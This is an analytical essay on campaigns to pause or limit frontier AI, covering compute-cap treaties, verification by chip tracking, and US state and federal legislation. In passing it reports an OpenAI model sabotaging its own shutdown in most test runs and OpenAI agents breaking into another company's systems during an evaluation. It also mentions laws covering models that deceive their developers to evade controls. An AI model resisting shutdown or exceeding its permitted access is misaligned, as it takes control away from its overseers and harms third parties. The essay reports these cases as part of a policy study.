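In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No lab announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his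 own AI company in July.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, asked for much more: "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. It did not say who would impose the prohibition or judge when the conditions were met, so it is closer to a goal than to a specific demand. Its conditions are also harder to meet than those in the Berg letter on gene splicing, because both must be met, whereas the letter required only one of its conditions.

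PauseAI, an international campaign group founded in 2023, wants governments to agree a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control, with an international agency to oversee the rules. One version of its proposal covered any model that used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), or was expected to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

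The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost roughly $30,000 each. They would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using current AI applications. MIRI concedes that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

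Newer groups have made simpler demands. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* has a petition to "Freeze AI Now", and its partners include unions, climate groups and the Women's March. *#TeamHuman*, a statement by Team Human that YouTube creators have promoted, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

### Polls, crowds and politicians

The superintelligence statement had 71,390 signatures by one undated count. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported at the launch that the signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute.

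American polls show widespread worry about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, while slightly fewer than half put a high priority on competing with China. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a threat to human survival. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and all of the treaties would go further than that.

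The protests are growing from a very low base. PauseAI's first protest in Britain, in 2023, had two participants (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that a London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak. Another on 21 November drew around 1,000 according to Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, or hundreds according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses on 20 October, but only about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office (KQED 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*). The nuclear freeze movement had similar support in the polls, but its largest march drew nearly a million people.

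These crowds also want different things. Transformer found marchers in London who were worried about extinction, artists' livelihoods, and the water and energy that data centres use. Such a coalition can grow quickly, but rules on copyright or data centre construction might satisfy some of its members without stopping the training of more powerful models.

The campaigns have more political support than in 2023, when Charlie Harrison, studying protests against genetically modified crops, found no policymakers who favoured a pause. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. The head of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their words but wanted practical measures (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman demanding regulation. President Trump, whose consent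 any treaty would need, opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

### Drawing a clear line

"Superintelligence" seems to pass the test in which experts sort existing equipment, since few would put any current model in the forbidden class. But the statement would prohibit developing superintelligence, and developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A company could sincerely say that its next model would fall just short of superintelligence. It could also argue that a model that beats every scientist but cannot do some simple task does not outperform humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

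The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that definitions of AI keep changing and almost always refer to what computers cannot yet do. People once expected a machine that won at chess or Go to be intelligent, then reclassified it as a computer program once it existed. A ban on superintelligence could be weakened in the same way if people judge each new model ordinary after a few months of use.

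A limit on compute is much clearer. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and how long they run, so two engineers with the same records should get almost the same answer. But compute is an input, and limiting it doesn't limit the danger directly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scored above 86 per cent on MMLU with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. It would have exceeded PauseAI's limit on ability while using less than a third of the compute the proposal allowed.

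The two proposed treaties also set different limits on training compute. PauseAI would set the limit at about half the estimated compute used to train the original GPT-4, and MIRI at about a twentieth. Some models from 2025 used several hundred times as much compute as MIRI would allow. MIRI chose a low limit to leave a margin of safety. Its proposal is well defined but broad, since it would stop the main business of every leading laboratory and restrict academic research.

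### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years the same cap permits 27 (3 × 3 × 3) times as much effective training.

Epoch AI, a research institute, published the most widely used estimate of this rate in 2024. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) over three years.

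| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall per year | Effective training permitted after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6 times |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8-fold | 23 times |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147 times |

The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, developers using methods three years newer than GPT-4's could do about as much effective training as GPT-4 received while staying within MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on the estimate. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and outperformed it on many tests with about a sixth of the compute, which is almost exactly the reduction the estimate predicts.

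The estimate may not hold, because it rests on models released up to 2023 and AI now does a growing share of the research that makes training more efficient. If the halving time fell to four months, a cap would permit 512 times as much effective training after three years as it did at the start. A strict treaty could instead slow efficiency gains, because many of them come from experiments at a scale it would forbid.

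MIRI tries to solve the problem by restricting the research itself and by letting an international body lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold is straightforward, though each reduction would bring more laboratories and universities under the ban. Restricting research is much harder to enforce, because a few people with a small cluster may be enough to develop a useful idea. Developers could also get around a cap through distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger one's answers. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, two opponents of AI arms control, think DeepSeek "almost certainly" used the outputs of Western models. If a treaty left powerful existing models in use, developers could still train new models on their answers.

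### Chips, data centres and training reports

Researchers have proposed three main ways to check compliance. One is to track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Another is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from that computer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips.

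Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and check whether they are connected in a way that suits training. Reporting rules would make developers declare their large training runs, as the EU already does above 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would then have to verify these declarations without stealing the model. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors could rerun a short, randomly chosen part of it on a computer both sides trust and check whether the results match the snapshots.

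The most detailed recent assessment is a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They found that states could eventually detect cheating through six largely independent approaches, which combine security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. But some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against determined cheating. The report covered only development that uses thousands of advanced chips.

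That limitation matters more as a cap ages, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

- Sixteen of them, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unregistered, would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.
- About 800 running for a year could complete 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. They would use about a megawatt of power, too little to stand out in a satellite image.
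- A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the largest of 2025, would need about 145,000 of them for 100 days, and neither the buildings nor the electricity supply would be easy to hide.

Outsiders could therefore detect an attempt to match today's largest models, but not a cluster of 800 chips. Companies have sold millions of advanced chips, so an inventory that missed one in a thousand could miss several such clusters. These gaps might not matter at first, because a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model far behind the ones already in use. But after several years of improvements in training methods, the same cluster could be dangerous, so even if a treaty's verification was tolerable at the start, it would need to keep improving.

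Current controls on chips leak. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They also argue that inspecting a data centre reveals little about what its models are for, because the same model can draft a legal document, write a phishing email and help to design a protein. Vaynman and Volpe found the same problem with technologies that have many uses and look alike in military and civilian form. This objection is stronger against banning dangerous uses of AI than against limiting the size of training runs, which inspectors could measure without knowing what the model was for.

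### Dodge and Hochberg's case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg base their case mainly on AI's military value and the likelihood of cheating. They expect China to sign an agreement, break it and gain time to catch up, while the rule of law makes the United States comply. They say Germany exploited the Treaty of Versailles this way and the Soviet Union did the same with its arms agreements. They see "essentially zero" chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies. Instead, they want the United States to advance as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, tools and expertise.

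Plenty of evidence shows that AI has military value. Dodge and Hochberg report that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's software to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, although only about four of the break-ins succeeded.

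The commercial stakes are just as large, and far exceed what Monsanto and DuPont had to lose. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, though Dodge and Hochberg note that actual spending lagged well behind. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day as investors reacted to a cheap Chinese model.

Dodge and Hochberg call computing power, models and talent unsuitable for inspection, but they rely on controlling chips, tools and talent to hold China back. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival, the same records would help them verify a treaty. Verification would demand more than a blockade, however, because a blockade can tolerate some smuggling and does not need inspectors inside China and the United States. Dodge and Hochberg also concede that finding some way to control the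 spread of the most capable models is "incredibly important". They cite experiments in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in seven of 100 with one.

Supporters of limits reply that rivals have restricted weapons they valued highly when each feared the other's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 and destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles after 1987. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the same comparison in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), saying that caps on missiles reduced the potential for destruction "while preserving each country's deterrent".

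Nuclear arms control is a better precedent for capping advanced AI than for halting it. The superpowers never accepted the complete halt that the freeze campaign demanded. Both kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating could not have been decisive. A ban on superintelligence resembles a limit of zero nuclear weapons, where one hidden violation might give the violator a huge advantage.

However, a state that can control its nuclear weapons might not be able to control superintelligence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state cheats only if it expects to gain from having the weapon. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would keep to a ban even if nobody could detect a violation, but one that trusted its engineers to control it would expect to gain enormously from building it. The amount of verification a treaty needs therefore depends on the government most confident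 that it can control superintelligence, and persuading that government of the danger may help as much as better inspections.

### What the laboratories have promised

In January 2026, Amodei (2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people who warned about AI had "called for extreme actions" without enough evidence. By September he was asking for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. By the end of the day, the four biggest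 laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Stop the AI Race, an American protest group, has asked the laboratories to promise to stop if others do, not just to endorse a slower pace. No leading laboratory is known to have made a binding commitment to do so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, but he was answering a hypothetical question. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has never acted on that promise.

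Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November Anthropic added a small limit on speed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, so investors seem to have expected the limits to cost little.

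In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations once it begins to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the proposed legal period would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

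Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thinks Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. DuPont similarly supported limits on CFCs when it expected to profit from substitutes, and the limits still worked. But an AI laboratory that stopped improving its models would have no substitute to sell, only its existing models.

### Scores on the earlier features

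The table applies the same tests used for the ten earlier cases. It also includes Amodei's waiting period, which comes from a company but is the most specific cap now under discussion.

| Demand | Military value | Narrowness | Verifiability | Parties needed | Commercial cost | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Medium | Medium | Low | A few laboratories | Medium | Yes |
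| Ban on superintelligence, 2025 | High | Low | Low | Many, led by the US and China | High | Some |
| PauseAI's treaty | High | Medium | Medium | Many, led by the US and China | High | Some |
| MIRI's treaty, 2025 | High | Medium | Medium | Many, led by the US and China | High | Some |
| Legal waiting period of 60–90 days, 2026 | Medium | Medium | Low | The US at first | Medium | Yes |

The demand in the 2023 letter scores surprisingly well, given how little it achieved. The proposed pause was short, only a few laboratories had to take part, and they could have kept selling their existing models. But unlike the biologists of 1974, those laboratories had not helped write the request, and they could not check whether their competitors were complying.

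The superintelligence ban scores low for narrowness because nobody can say which training run would break it, though a medium score would also be reasonable because the ban would leave every current product legal. The two treaties set clear numerical limits but get only medium scores, MIRI's because it would forbid a great deal and PauseAI's because it added a test of ability whose result developers could only estimate beforehand.

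The waiting period covers one use of one model, but "research aimed at improving capabilities" is vague when AI writes much of a laboratory's code. The waiting period also restricts work inside the company that satellites could not detect, so checking compliance would require evaluators with access to the staff and their computers.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI is more widely useful than anything in the earlier cases. Landmines have one purpose, and CFCs had only a few. AI's wide use raises the economic cost of a halt and gives almost every industry a reason to oppose it. It also makes AI visible to millions of people who may come to dislike it, whereas few voters ever came to dislike lasers or ozone-depleting chemicals.

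Speed is a more serious problem for campaigners. The landmine treaty, one of the fastest on record, took 14 months to negotiate. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If he is roughly right, a treaty negotiated at that pace would arrive too late. Trained models are also easy to copy. An inspector can watch a soldier blow up a stock of mines, but cannot prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A limit on dangerous models therefore has to take effect before anyone trains them.

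Private companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons and most of the landmines. A treaty on AI therefore has to bind companies that may resist it or move, but a government can also act against a company without giving up any of its own weapons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls to its newest models, and the company temporarily withdrew them. The dispute was over security rather than a pause in training, but it shows that a government can stop a product quickly.

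AI campaigners have some advantages over earlier campaigns. Almost all the most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Campaigners against landmines had no such small group of suppliers to target. The people building AI also say publicly that it might kill everyone, which the makers of lasers, mines and modified seeds never said of their products. These warnings make the danger harder to dismiss, but no company has yet stopped building AI because of them.

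The advantage in chips may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and expect it to last that long only with much stricter enforcement. China is building its own chip industry, partly in response to American export controls. A treaty that relied on tracking chips would be easiest to verify now, while a few allied countries still control the supply, but the American government uses that control to stay ahead of China.

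## Demands for limited AI rules

A government can make AI companies test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents without stopping development or waiting for China to agree. Many groups that favour a halt also ask for such rules. The Future of Life Institute, which launched the statement against superintelligence, signed a letter to the US Senate in September 2026 with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations. The letter set out the least they would accept in a federal law: binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Congress had passed no such law by early December, but California, New York and the European Union had adopted limited rules.

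### SB 1047 and SB 53

Two California bills come close to a controlled comparison. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the final text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
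|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million, and some models adapted from these | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with the main duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care not to produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and do not release one | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
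| When duties begin | Before training | Mostly at release |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

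Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security. That objection cannot explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 differs from SB 1047 far more in its duties than in its scope. SB 1047 would have let a court find a company careless even if it had followed its own policies, while SB 53 lets the company write the policy it is held to. The company can later weaken that policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can penalise a company for breaking its policy or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 gives the state no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

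The penalties also shrank between SB 1047 and SB 53. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a training run that cost $1 billion could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its main duties.

Even the reporting duty in SB 53 is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on the deception clause.

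Opposition to the two bills differed accordingly. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. After winning amendments, Anthropic decided that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It endorsed SB 53 outright, and OpenAI and Meta fought that bill much less openly, though trade associations still opposed it. City & State New York (2025) reports that pressure from AI developers led to significant changes to SB 53.

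The California legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but the governor vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) records that the Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly.

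The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that SB 53 placed very little burden on the companies. According to its preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They accepted a rule they mostly followed anyway, like the governments in Scott Barrett's models of environmental treaties.

But other things had also changed by 2025. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and their report gave him a policy of his own to sign. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the shift from liability to transparency as partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. The defeated bill may also have made its successor look moderate, though the experiments on radical flanks are not enough to establish this.

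SB 53 may still achieve more than you would expect from its penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends it as a way to collect evidence for later laws, since companies know more about their models than any regulator does. The paper also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the federal proposals that go well beyond SB 53 came after a summer of alarming incidents, which probably did more to prompt them than anything companies had published under the law.

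### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which included some of the features that Newsom had rejected. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

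Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her opening offer to legislators was almost a copy of SB 53. After a stalemate, legislators won back some of what she had removed. She signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

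The compromise on New York's RAISE Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and put a new office in the state's financial regulator in charge. But it dropped the ban on dangerous releases. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

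Legislators also changed which companies count as large. The original test was spending over $100 million on compute. The new one is California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The leading laboratories meet both thresholds, so narrowing the definition did little for the companies with the most to lose from the bill. It mainly helps well-funded laboratories that train large models but sell almost nothing, and those laboratories might be just as dangerous.

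In both states, the governor removed the duties that could have stopped a release and kept the ones that require disclosure. This is weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because Hochul was copying California and dealing with many of the same companies.

### Government testing before release

The federal government began testing models for its own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security and concentrated on blocking state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the White House's change in attitude to that announcement.

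An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but events that month made cooperation look less than voluntary. The Commerce Department's export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, the administration was reported to have approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress says this approval formalised the practice of getting government permission for releases.

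Campaigners deserve only indirect credit for the testing. Safety researchers had called for a government testing body, and the current one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), grew out of an institute that the Biden administration founded in 2023. But the White House had ignored campaigners for months, and it changed its position when a model threatened the security of government computers. The break-in by OpenAI's agents cannot have caused the change, because it happened after the order.

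So far, companies have delayed or withdrawn only a few models for several weeks, which is more than the 2023 pause letter achieved. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the tests are, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The arrangement may not last, because it depends on an order that any president can cancel.

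### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have recently gained inside access to AI companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access much like an employee's to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

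In its first assessment under these arrangements, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster, so METR could not share what it had learned in full. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between detection and secrecy in arms control.

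Incidents and the threat of legislation seem to have done more than campaigning to bring about the companies' commitments. The companies made them after the summer's break-ins and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 13 September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require every company to have them. Three days later, the groups that wrote to the Senate welcomed the companies' promises but objected that they were voluntary.

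*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Whether those auditors get as much access as METR will matter more than whether every company meets the deadline.

### Nudification apps and nuclear weapons

Two prohibitions are narrow enough to resemble the ban on blinding lasers. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU added the ban to its AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July.

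Nearly every feature of the case favoured this ban. The apps have no military value, and the large AI companies lose almost nothing by giving them up. A regulator can test an app by using it. Victims could describe the harm, which is personal and easy to trace, as Keck and Sikkink would expect of a successful campaign. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. Campaigners against image abuse had demanded action for years. The scandal made their demand more urgent and gave them an opening, because the EU was already revising its law.

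The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had lobbied hard for the delay. The ban is a real gain for the people it protects, but it covers a small and widely hated product, while the delay applies to much more valuable ones. The ban is therefore not a sign that the EU is becoming stricter about AI in general.

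The other prohibition is a sentence that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress and many arms control experts had urged such a commitment. But both governments had strong reasons of their own to make it, since neither wanted a computer to start a war or a rival to let a computer make that decision.

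The statement commits both sides to very little. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that detects an attack, picks targets or recommends a response, so a president might keep formal control while relying on a false automated warning. It is not a treaty and has no means of verification. Inspecting the software that controls nuclear weapons would expose some of each country's most closely guarded secrets. Both countries may still comply, because neither would gain much by cheating. The main threat to their continued restraint is that one might come to fear an attack too fast for people to answer.

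### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
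| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| Liability for what models do | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |
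| Pace of development | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The July version of FRONTIER also included civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that ignored the law for a month could therefore owe about $30 million, far more than under the California or New York laws.

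SAFE AI is the most ambitious of the three. It would let CAISI demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also be the slowest to take effect, since the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Its sponsors had released only an outline and a discussion draft by early December.

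The summer's incidents directly influenced these proposals. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says OpenAI's hack led legislators to press for mandatory incident reports and testing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". But Trahan's office had summarised the first version of FRONTIER by 21 July, too early for the hack to have shaped much of it.

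Campaigners have had more visible influence on the treatment of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state rules for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework so far but would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so many state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft still contained an override in September. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which meets one of the conditions in the campaigners' letter.

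MONITOR and SAFE AI also come close to the letter's demand for binding government standards, but FRONTIER does not. All three include some form of independent or government testing. None of them binds a company yet, so the gains so far are in what politicians are willing to propose.

### Industry spending

Technology investors and executives have spent heavily to prevent strict AI rules, and above all to stop states from writing different ones. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

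The effect of this spending is unclear. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before the committees existed. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act soon after they had made an example of its sponsor, but she also had ordinary reasons to avoid clashing with a large industry. The industry has not yet achieved its main federal goal, a ban on state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop such a ban from a budget bill, and the latest proposals would leave state laws in place. Companies may get more for their money by spending against particular clauses. For example, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the trade group NetChoice argues audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets.

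### Which provisions are likeliest to pass

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass, so a law will probably need Republican support. Each provision's features suggest whether it could get that support.

Of these demands, campaigns are most likely to win published safety frameworks and incident reports. California already requires them, New York soon will, and the leading companies know how to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on frameworks even as governments have lost interest in other kinds of AI regulation. A federal reporting rule might also improve on the state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft it examined would cover some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, but not models that deceive their developers.

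Compulsory outside testing has a good chance too, because two of the largest developers have already given evaluators access. The companies will probably win broad rights to redact the results. An emergency power to block a model is also fairly likely, even though it could cost a company a great deal. The administration has in effect used such a power already, so Congress would be giving the government a power it wants. Companies might also prefer a statute with a right of appeal to an unexplained letter from the Commerce Department.

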